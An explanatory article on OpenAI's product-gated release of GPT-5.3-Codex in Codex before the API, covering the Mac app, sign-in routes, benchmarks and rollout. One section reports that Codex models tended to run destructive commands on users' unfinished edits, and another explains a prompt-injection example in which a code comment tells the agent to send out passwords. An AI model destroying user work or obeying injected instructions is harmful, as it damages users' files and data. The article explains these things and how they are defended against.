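# GPT-5.3-Codex and the Codex Mac App: Why OpenAI Released the Model in Codex Before Its API

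## Codex, the OpenAI API and the two ways to sign in

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, to paying ChatGPT users in Codex. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and it had gained a Mac desktop app three days earlier. OpenAI held the model back from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models, until 24 February. Some months later, OpenAI withdrew the model from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers but kept it in the API.

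The February arrangement is an example of product-gated distribution, in which a developer offers a model only inside its own product and not as a component for other software. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), addressed the lack of API access in one line, which said the company was "working to safely enable API access soon". Understanding that line requires some knowledge of how Codex works and what OpenAI learns about a user from each kind of sign-in.

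### The model and the program around it

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Codex describes an agent that can "read, modify, and run code". Typical jobs include tracing a bug, adding a feature, explaining an unfamiliar codebase and reviewing a colleague's changes. When a chatbot writes a function, the user has to paste it into a file, run it and report any errors, whereas an agent does these steps itself.

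The language model cannot carry them out alone, because it only takes in and produces text. A second program, called the harness, runs the commands and edits the files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness does this, using the example of a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a codebase to newcomers.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's sentence, general instructions for the model, a list of available tools (such as running a shell command or searching the web), a note on which folders Codex may write to, and the name of the current folder. It sends this prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. The model first returns a tool call, in this case an instruction to print the contents of the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the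 prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single request. It ends when the model produces an ordinary message for the user, such as a note that the diagram is in place. The main result is the edited file, which by then is already on the user's disk.

The harness also limits what the agent can do. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March 2026, commands on a user's own machine run by default in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The sandbox blocks network access and confines changes to the project folder, and Codex asks for the user's approval before going beyond those limits. The sandbox and approvals protect users from an agent's mistakes, but they would do little to stop a user from misusing the model, because a single command-line flag turns both off. The harness's source code is also public, and Bolin notes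 that users can point it at any server that accepts the same kind of request. OpenAI's firmest control is therefore over the model on its own servers and over who may send requests to it.

People can use Codex in four ways. The desktop app manages many agents at once. The command-line tool (CLI) runs in a terminal, and an extension adds Codex to code editors such as VS Code. On the web, Codex copies the user's project into an isolated container in OpenAI's cloud and works there. GPT-5.3-Codex was available in all four on launch day to anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan.

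### One request, two routes

Suppose a developer finds that the "Save" button on a settings page does not save anything, and asks the Codex CLI to fix it.

The first time a developer uses the CLI with ChatGPT sign-in, it opens a browser window where they log in to ChatGPT. The browser then passes an access token back to the CLI, which stores it and reuses it for later requests. According to documentation from Docker, a developer-tools company whose own agent can connect the same way, those requests go to a ChatGPT server that handles Codex traffic. The work counts against the subscription, with no separate charge for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads or writes. Each plan has its own usage limits, and subscribers who want more can buy credits. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* listed Plus at $20 a month and Pro from $100, with five or twenty times as much Codex usage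 as Plus.

When someone signs in with ChatGPT, OpenAI can link each request to an account with a plan and a history. If the account belongs to an employer's workspace, the employer's permissions and data-retention settings apply. Codex in the cloud accepts only ChatGPT sign-in, and people who log in with an email address and password must set up multi-factor authentication before using it.

The same developer could instead give the CLI an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying API customer. Codex fixes the bug in the same way, but OpenAI bills the customer's API account for every token at standard API rates, and that account's data settings apply instead of ChatGPT's. Cloud features such as automatic code review on GitHub are unavailable. OpenAI recommends API keys for automated work, such as a job that runs whenever a team changes its code.

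Most of an API's uses, though, are outside Codex. A start-up might sell its own bug-fixing service, with its own harness and website. Its customers log in to the start-up's site and may never deal with OpenAI. When one of them reports the broken "Save" button, the start-up's server sends a request to OpenAI under the start-up's key, and the start-up pays for the tokens. Requests from thousands of people may use that same key. From the key alone, OpenAI can tell which company is paying but not who typed the request.

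The two routes are technically similar. Bolin describes the Codex CLI as sending its requests through the Responses API, OpenAI's standard format for querying a model, and Docker reports that the ChatGPT server for Codex uses the same format. The message format therefore gave OpenAI no obvious reason to open one route before the other. The routes differ in their credentials, their billing and how much OpenAI knows about the person using Codex.

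Access to GPT-5.3-Codex in February therefore depended mainly on how users signed in, and only partly on whether they used Codex. An OpenAI guide from December 2025 showed CLI users how to switch from ChatGPT sign-in to an API key by changing one line in a settings file, and suggested doing so when their ChatGPT credits ran out. After 5 February, users who switched lost access to the newest model, even on the same computer and in the same program. In June, months after the model became available through the API, the OpenAI manual still listed "delayed access to new models like GPT-5.3-Codex" among the terms for API-key users. That wording seems to describe a standing condition of using Codex with an API key, with GPT-5.3-Codex as one example.

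### What GPT-5.3-Codex added

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded GPT-5.2-Codex, released in mid-December 2025. OpenAI said the new model combined its predecessor's coding ability with the broader reasoning of the general-purpose GPT-5.2. It was also the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity risk. According to the launch post, it was 25% faster for Codex users because of improvements to the serving infrastructure. OpenAI also called it the company's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to debug training, manage deployment and interpret test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) judged headlines about a model that "built itself" an overstatement.

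At launch, OpenAI mostly cited two benchmarks as evidence of the model's coding ability. One of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, measures work at the command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it as a set of 89 tasks, such as compiling code, training a machine-learning model or configuring a system, each with a written instruction, a container to work in and automatic checks on the result. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, which Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page says is usually averaged over repeated runs. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, against 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a gain of about twelve tasks.

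*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests models on changes to large existing codebases, using real changes from the histories of software projects. The model gets the code as it stood before a change, along with a description of what needs doing, and has to write the change. An answer counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and some tasks could take a professional days. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% on the public set of 731 tasks, against 56.4% for its predecessor. The difference is about three tasks, too few to show that the new model was better at this kind of work.

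The largest jump in the launch post was on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. The score rose from 38.2% to 64.7%, compared with about 72% for humans. All of these are OpenAI's own results from February 2026, with the model at its highest reasoning setting.

Later models have passed them. The table below combines OpenAI's launch figures with SWE-Bench Pro scores that R&D World (2026) gathered from the developers' documents. GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score comes from an April 2026 leaderboard snapshot on Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* page. The version 2.1 scores come from the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page.

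| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% | 64.0% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.8% | 77.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | – | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | – | 83.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 87.4% |

The last two columns need to be read separately. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, and most of the models it re-tested scored higher on the corrected version. Some of the original tasks allowed too little computing power or time for a valid solution to finish, and others had instructions that did not match their tests.

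OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that the company had urged other researchers to adopt SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI then audited the test, found 30% of its tasks broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes the withdrawal. A gap as wide as the one between 56.8% and 80.0% is probably still meaningful, but a gap of 0.4 points is not.

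The harness also affects these numbers. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in the Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. A company that builds its own agent around a model from the API may get noticeably different results from those Codex users see.

### The contest with Claude Code

OpenAI released all this while a rival coding agent was growing quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had opened Claude Code to the public in May 2025. In December Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November, and named Netflix, Spotify, KPMG, L'Oréal and Salesforce among its users. Willison (2025) explains in *Anthropic acquires Bun* that run-rate revenue projects the current month's revenue over a full year. Claude Code was therefore taking in roughly $83 million a month. Anthropic had reported a company-wide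 run rate of $7 billion in October, which would make Claude Code about a seventh of its business.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Codex app for macOS to speed up software projects* (2026) cited reports that the annualised figure rose by at least another $100 million in December. It also speculated that Claude Code's success may have pushed OpenAI to put more resources into Codex, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

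OpenAI responded that Codex usage had doubled since mid-December and that more than a million developers had used it in the past month. A user count and a revenue projection are not enough to determine which company was ahead. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, reported that Anthropic appeared to be outpacing OpenAI among corporate customers, though OpenAI disputed some of the data.

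Nolan described an "increasingly cutthroat" fight between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be the platform on which developers build software. Individual developers could still use products from more than one of these companies. Peter Steinberger, whose AI agent OpenClaw had just gone viral, said he had built it entirely with Codex but recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus as the model to run inside it.

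Nolan saw the new Codex app as an attempt to strengthen OpenAI's position with developers like these. The app ran on GPT-5.2-Codex when it launched on 2 February. Three days later, its paying users got a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not yet available to OpenAI's API customers.

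## The Codex app for Mac and its first million downloads

OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) presented the new macOS program as "a command center for agents". OpenAI argued that agents could now work on a task for hours or days, so developers' main difficulty had become directing several at once, which terminals and code editors were not built for. After a few days of preview access, Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Codex app* that it was a solid app with a nice interface over what the Codex CLI could already do. He considered skills and automations the most notable additions.

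OpenAI also hoped to attract new users. Nolan reported that the company had designed the app to be more intuitive than earlier versions of Codex, whose users had mostly been software engineers.

### Several agents on one project

Suppose the developer with the broken "Save" button also needs to give the settings page a new layout and write tests for some older code on the same website. In the app, the developer opens the project and starts a thread for each job, which is a separate conversation with its own agent. The app also loads session history and settings from the CLI and the editor extension, so earlier work on the site is already there.

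If all three agents edited the same folder, they would soon interfere with each other's work. The repair and the new layout both involve the settings page, and one agent's tests could fail because another had left a file half finished. The app avoids this by giving each agent its own worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same project history, so the developer's folder stays as it was. Worktrees are a feature of Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, users can also let an agent work directly in their own folder or send the job to the cloud.

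Worktrees postpone conflicts between agents but do not prevent them. If the repair and the redesign change the same lines, someone still has to combine the two versions at the end.

The redesign agent needs the new layout, which a designer has made in Figma, an online design program. The developer can use a skill, which is a bundle of instructions, reference files and scripts for one kind of task. With the Figma skill, Codex fetches the design's details, images and screenshots and turns them into interface code. The developer can ask for a skill by name or let Codex choose one. The app came with a library of skills, including ones for publishing a website and editing spreadsheets. Teams can also write their own and store them with the project's code, so that everyone's Codex follows the same procedure.

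When the repair agent finishes, the developer reviews a diff, which shows the lines the agent removed and added. The agent may have fixed the button but also deleted a check that stopped people from saving a blank email address. The developer can comment on the diff to ask for the check back, or open the file in an editor and restore it by hand.

With three agents running, this kind of checking can take up much of the day. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that a growing number of heavy users of coding agents felt mentally "fried" from supervising several at once. Even so, more than 60% of Codex users by then ran at least two tasks at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April.

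The developer might also want to know each morning whether the site's automated tests failed overnight. An automation runs a saved instruction on a schedule, optionally with a skill, and puts the result in a queue for review. OpenAI's staff used automations to sort incoming bug reports, summarise test failures and write daily release briefs. At launch, automations ran only while the user's computer was on, and OpenAI was still building a cloud version.

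To show how long an agent could keep working, OpenAI had Codex build a 3D kart-racing game with eight tracks and eight characters. Codex used more than 7 million tokens. OpenAI said Codex worked independently from "just one initial user prompt", a detailed specification that gave the length of each speed boost to a tenth of a second. But OpenAI also sent follow-up messages to keep the agent going. It picked these at random from a list of ten, so nobody had to supply new ideas along the way. One message asked Codex to play the game, find missing features and add them.

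### What the Mac sandbox blocks

The app uses the CLI's sandbox, which by default blocks network access and edits outside the project folder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that on a Mac the sandbox relies on Seatbelt, a part of macOS that restricts what a program may do, so the limits hold even when the model picks a command it should not run.

In the example, the agent writing tests may need to download a testing library. The download command fails inside the sandbox, and Codex asks the developer for permission to run it outside. A developer who doesn't want to be asked each time can write a rule that always allows that command. The sandbox would also block an agent that tried to change a file in a different project.

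The network block helps protect users from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a comment in borrowed code might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to a website. With the network off, the agent may still try to obey, but its commands cannot send the passwords anywhere. Hostile text can still reach the model through cached web search, which is available by default and returns stored copies of web pages instead of live ones.

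The sandbox offers much less protection inside the project folder, where the agent has to be able to edit and delete files. OpenAI warned that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy work. It had also found that Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across the user's edits. To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Worktrees probably help too, since an agent in its own folder is less likely to run into the developer's unfinished changes.

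OpenAI's plans for a wider audience depend partly on these protections. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Kahn (2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*) that very little in the agent was specific to coding. He argued that if OpenAI could "sandbox it properly" for people without technical skills, it could bring coding agents to billions of users.

### From 200,000 downloads to a million

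The early download figures came from posts on X by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Codex Gains Early Traction as OpenAI Pushes Agent-Led Coding* reported the first, more than 200,000 downloads on launch day. eWeek's *1M Downloads Later, OpenAI Hints Codex’s Free Ride Won’t Last* (2026) reported the next on 10 February. Altman wrote that "More than 1 million people downloaded Codex App in the first week", and that total Codex users had grown by over 60% in that week. On 4 March, Kahn still gave the download total as more than 1 million, so either downloads had slowed sharply or OpenAI was repeating an old figure.

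A download count doesn't show whether people opened the app, gave an agent any work or came back a week later. It also counts both newcomers and developers who already used Codex in a terminal and wanted a better interface.

OpenAI's later figures allow a rough estimate of that mix. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put weekly users at more than 5 million, over six times as many as when the app launched, which implies about 800,000 at the start of February. If Altman's 60% also referred to weekly users, Codex gained about 500,000 in the app's first week, when the app was downloaded a million times. Roughly half of the downloads would then have come from people who were already using Codex or who did not start using it that week.

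### Why the growth is hard to explain

OpenAI changed several things within the same seven days. Along with the app, it opened Codex for a limited time to people on ChatGPT's Free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. It also doubled the usage limits on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans everywhere Codex was available. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February, and OpenAI's Super Bowl advertisement aired on 8 February.

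The dates narrow down the causes of the downloads a little. The first 200,000 came before the new model and the advertisement, so neither caused them. The advertisement aired on the evening of the seventh day, so it had only a few hours to affect the first-week total. The doubled limits probably increased usage more than downloads, since they went to people who already had Codex and could benefit without installing anything. Free access made Codex available to many more people, but they too could use it without the app.

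The remaining 800,000 or so downloads are much harder to divide among possible causes. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, paying users had just received twice their usual allowance, and many free users were trying Codex for the first time in an app that was three days old. Separating these effects would require daily downloads for each plan, and Altman gave only totals. Ideally, OpenAI would also have made one change without the others for some users, for example by offering free access in one country a week early.

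Journalists have explained the growth in different ways. eWeek attributed the downloads partly to the free offer, while Kahn linked the rise in users to the new model. Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex* listed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and the app together as the likely causes.

Kahn and Fast Company also differ on when the growth began. Both reported that weekly users had tripled and that the number of tokens Codex processed had grown fivefold, but Kahn measured from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and Fast Company from the start of the year. Fast Company's period fits the other figures better. Kahn's figure of 1.6 million weekly users in early March is nearly three times the approximately 600,000 Codex had at the start of 2026, but only twice the estimated 800,000 it had at the app's launch. Some of the growth that Kahn attributed to GPT-5.3-Codex therefore probably happened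 before its release.

### Which model Free and Go users got

The app launched with GPT-5.2-Codex. Three days later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex to "paid ChatGPT plans," which excluded Free users. It was less clear whether Go users were included, because Go costs money but OpenAI's launch post for the app had grouped it with the Free plan rather than with the paid plans whose limits it was doubling. eWeek described the app as powered by GPT-5.3-Codex, but many of the people who downloaded the app in its first million downloads may have had no official access to that model.

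Some free users did get GPT-5.3-Codex. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded for free* (2026), people on the Free plan reported that GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.4 had worked for them until about 9 March, when Codex began rejecting both models with an error message. The posts do not show when this access began, so it is unclear whether free users had GPT-5.3-Codex during the app's first week.

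In February, Altman wrote that Codex would stay available to Free and Go users after the promotion, but "we may have to reduce limits there". In March, OpenAI took away the newest models instead of reducing limits. In a reply quoted in *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded for free*, OpenAI said that keeping GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 for paid subscriptions was "necessary to ensure capacity for paid subscribers". Free users could still use GPT-5.2-Codex.

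One of them complained that OpenAI had given no notice and that the older model could not properly continue a project begun with GPT-5.4. Another remembered a mid-February CLI message saying free access would end entirely on 2 March, so the outcome was milder than the change it announced. Several people with Plus or Business accounts reported the same error, and OpenAI asked paying customers who saw it to file a separate bug report.

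### The Windows version

When the Mac app launched, developers on Windows could use Codex in the CLI, a code editor or a browser, but had no desktop app. In its launch post, OpenAI promised them one but didn't give a date or explain why it had started with the Mac. The Windows app arrived on 4 March. By then more than 500,000 developers had joined the waiting list, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*. That was half the Mac app's first-week download count, although joining a list takes less effort than installing a program.

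Seatbelt exists only on Apple's systems, so the Windows app needed a different sandbox. OpenAI built one that runs an agent's commands under user accounts with reduced permissions, so Windows itself controls which files they can reach. Agents can work directly in PowerShell, a standard Windows command line, without developers having to set up a Linux environment or a virtual machine first. OpenAI also published the sandbox's source code. Building the sandbox may account for some of the month's delay, though OpenAI's system card already listed a native Windows sandbox for Codex on 5 February.

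### Weekly users after February

Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in early March, when some consumers were boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Kahn could not tell whether any developers had left Codex as a result. By 2 June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers, whom OpenAI counted separately from developers, and their numbers were growing more than three times as fast.

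Later figures combine Codex with ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July, when it merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the two products together passed 8 million weekly users within days. OpenAI was also resetting everyone's usage limits as it reached user milestones, so the growth again coincided with a promotion.

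The total reached about 20 million in August, according to 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the latest figure, from OpenAI's developer conference in late September, as more than 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work.

字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) objected in July that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of these people had moved from Codex and how many were ChatGPT users trying an agent for the first time. The 5 million reported in June is therefore the last figure directly comparable with those from February and March.

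## Who could use GPT-5.3-Codex between 5 and 24 February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex was exclusive to Codex for four days. On 9 February, GitHub began offering it in Copilot, a competing coding assistant. Most companies that build on OpenAI's API had to wait until 24 February.

| Date | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex app, CLI, editor extension and web | Paying ChatGPT users, through ChatGPT sign-in |
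| 9 February | GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub Copilot, as a gradual rollout | Copilot Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise customers, through GitHub accounts |
| 12 February | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and faster model, in the Codex app, CLI and VS Code extension | ChatGPT Pro subscribers |
| 12 February | Spark in the API | A few companies chosen by OpenAI |
| 24 February | GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Responses API and Microsoft Foundry | API customers above the free tier, and Microsoft's customers |
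| 25 February | GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot on github.com and in Visual Studio | The same four Copilot plans |

API customers were one version behind during those 19 days. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), they had been able to use GPT-5.2-Codex since 14 January, and OpenAI had made it about 40% faster for them on 3 February.

### Why access depended on the sign-in

In the Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex was available to subscribers signed in with ChatGPT but not to people using an API key. Subscribers could also use it unattended, because a script can start the CLI, give it an instruction and collect the result under ChatGPT sign-in. From 5 February, a subscriber could, for example, have had it review the day's code every night. OpenAI recommended API keys for automated work, but anyone who followed that advice in February got the older model.

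There is no good evidence of which outside tools could run GPT-5.3-Codex through ChatGPT sign-in in February. Docker's agent can connect through the same login, so a subscriber might have been able to use the model in a program that OpenAI did not make. But OpenAI's servers could also have checked which program was sending the request.

It is just as unclear whether OpenAI permitted people to use the model in other programs. In its launch post, OpenAI offered the model "everywhere you can use Codex" and listed the four Codex surfaces, but it neither approved nor forbade use elsewhere. A developer who relied on an outside tool had no promise that it would keep working.

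Codex was also starting to appear in other companies' products. According to heise online's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, Apple had announced a few days before the model's release that version 26.3 of Xcode, its program for building apps, would include Codex and Claude as coding agents. Agents in Xcode can see a project's files, its build logs and Apple's documentation. Xcode users may have had the new model in February if they could sign in to Codex with ChatGPT, but heise online's account of the announcement does not cover sign-in.

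An eligible account did not guarantee immediate access. A Plus subscriber reported on OpenAI's community forum seeing only GPT-5.2-Codex in the web app, the ChatGPT app and the VS Code extension, and asked whether the new model should have appeared by then.

OpenAI again based access on how users signed in when it later withdrew the model. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, users reported losing access to models in both VS Code and the CLI.

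### Copilot gets the model during an outage

The 9 February rollout in GitHub Copilot gave people access to GPT-5.3-Codex without a ChatGPT sign-in or an OpenAI API key. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, sells Copilot through its own subscriptions, so users need a GitHub account but no ChatGPT plan. They can choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic.

GitHub offered the model on four paid Copilot plans but not on Copilot Free. Customers could select it in VS Code, GitHub's mobile app, the Copilot CLI and Copilot's coding agent. GitHub said the rollout would be gradual and told people who could not see the model to check back later.

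Individual subscribers did not have to change any settings. Six days earlier, GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026) had announced that new models would appear for them automatically. At companies with Copilot Business or Enterprise, an administrator first had to allow the model for staff.

For some large customers, that permission was slow to reach employees. GitHub's *Copilot Policy Propagation Delays* (2026) traces the problem to a code change on 3 February that created more background work each time an enterprise updated its Copilot settings. When new models launched on 5 and 7 February, many enterprises updated their settings at once, creating a backlog. Changes could take up to 24 hours to apply until GitHub fixed the fault on 10 February, and the backlog cleared the next morning. If an administrator enabled GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day,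 colleagues might therefore still have been unable to use it on 10 February.

GitHub also had two outages on 9 February. GitHub (2026) put the total disruption at about 2 hours and 43 minutes in its February availability report. Users had trouble loading pages, uploading code and using Copilot.

GPT-5.3-Codex may have contributed to the outages. Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, said that GitHub kept each user's settings, including rules about which models they could use, in a database cluster that also handled logins. GitHub normally refreshed its temporary copies of those settings every 12 hours. On 7 February, staff cut the interval to two hours so that another new model would reach customers sooner.

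The change caused no trouble over the weekend, when traffic was low. On Monday, weekday traffic returned, and many people updated two popular apps whose latest versions read far more data from GitHub. Fedorov listed "another new model release" as the third cause. He did not name the model, but GPT-5.3-Codex fits the description, since GitHub announced it that day. Together, the extra reads and writes overwhelmed the database.

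It is less clear whether GitHub then paused the rollout. GitHub does not mention a pause in its two announcements of the model or in its reports on the outages. There is one indirect sign that its plan changed. Neowin's *GitHub Copilot adds GPT-5.3-Codex with 25% faster performance for agentic tasks*, which reported the first announcement, listed github.com among the places where customers could use the model, but GitHub's own post does not list it.

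On 25 February, GitHub announced that the model was available on github.com and in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment. GitHub may have planned to include github.com in the first wave, dropped it during the outages and restored it 16 days later, or it may have corrected a mistake in its post. Either way, the evidence suggests a delay on one part of Copilot but does not establish a general pause.

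GitHub's announcements also omit the terms on which OpenAI supplied the model. Copilot's users were GitHub's customers, so OpenAI would have depended on GitHub for information about who was sending requests. Neither announcement specifies what information GitHub passed on to OpenAI or whether OpenAI required extra safeguards.

### Cursor and the early partners for Spark

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also added GPT-5.3-Codex. It told users on its forum that the model was noticeably faster than GPT-5.2 and that many of its engineers now preferred it. As with Copilot, employers could restrict which models their staff used, so when an enterprise customer could not find GPT-5.3-Codex, the reply suggested asking the team's administrators.

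It is unclear from Cursor's announcement whether Cursor received the model around 9 February, as Copilot did, or only when the API opened. The announcement also includes no terms from OpenAI. Early access is plausible, partly because Cursor seems to have received the smaller Spark model before most API customers could use it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented Spark as a model for quick edits that a developer watches as they happen. It runs on chips from Cerebras, a maker of fast AI hardware, and can produce more than 1,000 tokens a second. By default it makes small changes and does not run tests unless the user asks. At launch it accepted only text and could handle 128,000 tokens at a time, compared with 400,000 for the full model.

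Spark's launch on 12 February was narrower than the full model's a week earlier. In Codex, OpenAI limited Spark to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, which excluded those on Plus, and it was not available in Codex on the web. Spark had its own usage limits, and OpenAI warned that users might have to queue when demand was high. The company was still adding data-centre capacity with Cerebras. It had judged that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching High cybersecurity capability.

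However, OpenAI gave "a small set of design partners" API access to Spark to learn how developers wanted to build the model into their products. It did not name the partners in the announcement.

Cursor was probably one of these partners. In *GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked for the model after seeing it in a competing product. One reply said access was "very limited right now". Another user, on Cursor's Ultra plan, reported that Spark had appeared in the editor the day before, with no price listed. A third, on the cheaper Pro+ plan, did not have it. The two users guessed that OpenAI had given Cursor early API access and that Cursor was releasing the model gradually. Their guess fits OpenAI's announcement but rests on one person's report.

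### The API opens at the old price

On 24 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex through the Responses API. Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft was also offering the model through Foundry, its service for accessing AI models. Neowin wrote that the model had at first been available only in Codex, although it had itself covered the model's arrival in Copilot. Vercel's *GPT 5.3 Codex is now on AI Gateway* announced that developers could also use the model through AI Gateway, which passes their requests to models from different companies.

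The price was the same as for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's page for the model lists these rates per million tokens:

| Type of token | Price |
|---|---|
| Input | $1.75 |
| Cached input | $0.175 |
| Output | $14.00 |

Cached input is text that OpenAI's servers have recently processed and can reuse. The discount matters for a coding agent because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model after every command. Suppose that, over one long bug fix, the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 20,000. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the cost is:

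- 200,000 new input tokens: $0.35
- 1,800,000 cached input tokens: $0.315
- 20,000 output tokens: $0.28

The total is about 95 cents. Without caching, the same job would cost $3.78.

Even with the API open, OpenAI excludes its free API tier from the model and sets limits for other customers according to how much they have used and spent. These limits range from 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute on the lowest paid tier to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute on the highest.

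### What three users could do

From 5 February, a developer who paid for ChatGPT Plus and worked in the Codex CLI could use GPT-5.3-Codex within her plan's limits. If she reached those limits, she could buy credits to keep using it, or switch to an API key and go back to GPT-5.2-Codex. The model began rolling out to GitHub Copilot on 9 February, so if she also paid for Copilot, she could use it there once the rollout reached her. From 24 February, she could switch to an API key and keep using GPT-5.3-Codex, paying for every token.

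A company might have an automated job that runs the Codex CLI with the company's API key to check each code change for bugs. On 5 February, that job could use GPT-5.2-Codex but not GPT-5.3-Codex. The company could have run the job under an employee's paid ChatGPT account instead, but every check would then have counted against that employee's allowance, and the company's traffic would have looked to OpenAI like heavy use by one subscriber.

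From 9 February, the company's programmers could use GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot if they had a suitable plan and an administrator allowed it. The automated job still could not use the model, because Copilot access did not make it available through the company's OpenAI API key. From 24 February, the company could switch the job to GPT-5.3-Codex by changing the model name in its settings, at the same price per token. The technical change was small because OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2-Codex through the Responses API.

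The third user is a start-up that sells its own bug-fixing tool. On 5 February, its engineers could use GPT-5.3-Codex to write the tool if they had paid ChatGPT accounts, but they could not build the model into it. Its customers got GPT-5.2-Codex or another company's model. The start-up might have asked customers to connect their own ChatGPT accounts, as Docker's agent allows. But each customer would have needed a paid plan, and the product would have relied on a connection that OpenAI had not clearly approved for this model.

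The start-up's position worsened on 9 February, when Copilot, a much larger competitor, could begin advertising the new model. The start-up still had no API access and, unless OpenAI selected it for early access, had to wait another 15 days.

From 24 February, a company with its own coding tool could offer GPT-5.3-Codex to its customers, though perhaps not to many at once. If each request contained 50,000 tokens of code and conversation, the lowest paid tier would allow only ten requests a minute across all the tool's users.

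## Why OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity risk

On launch day, Sam Altman wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. In the system card, however, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level, and applied the rating because it could not rule that out.

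### What High means

The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for judging dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a release needs. The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route.

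OpenAI defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, such as the need for skilled people, time and money. It says a model might do this by carrying out entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. The rating concerns sustained campaigns such as espionage or large-scale disruption. OpenAI treats phishing and basic malware as ordinary abuse.

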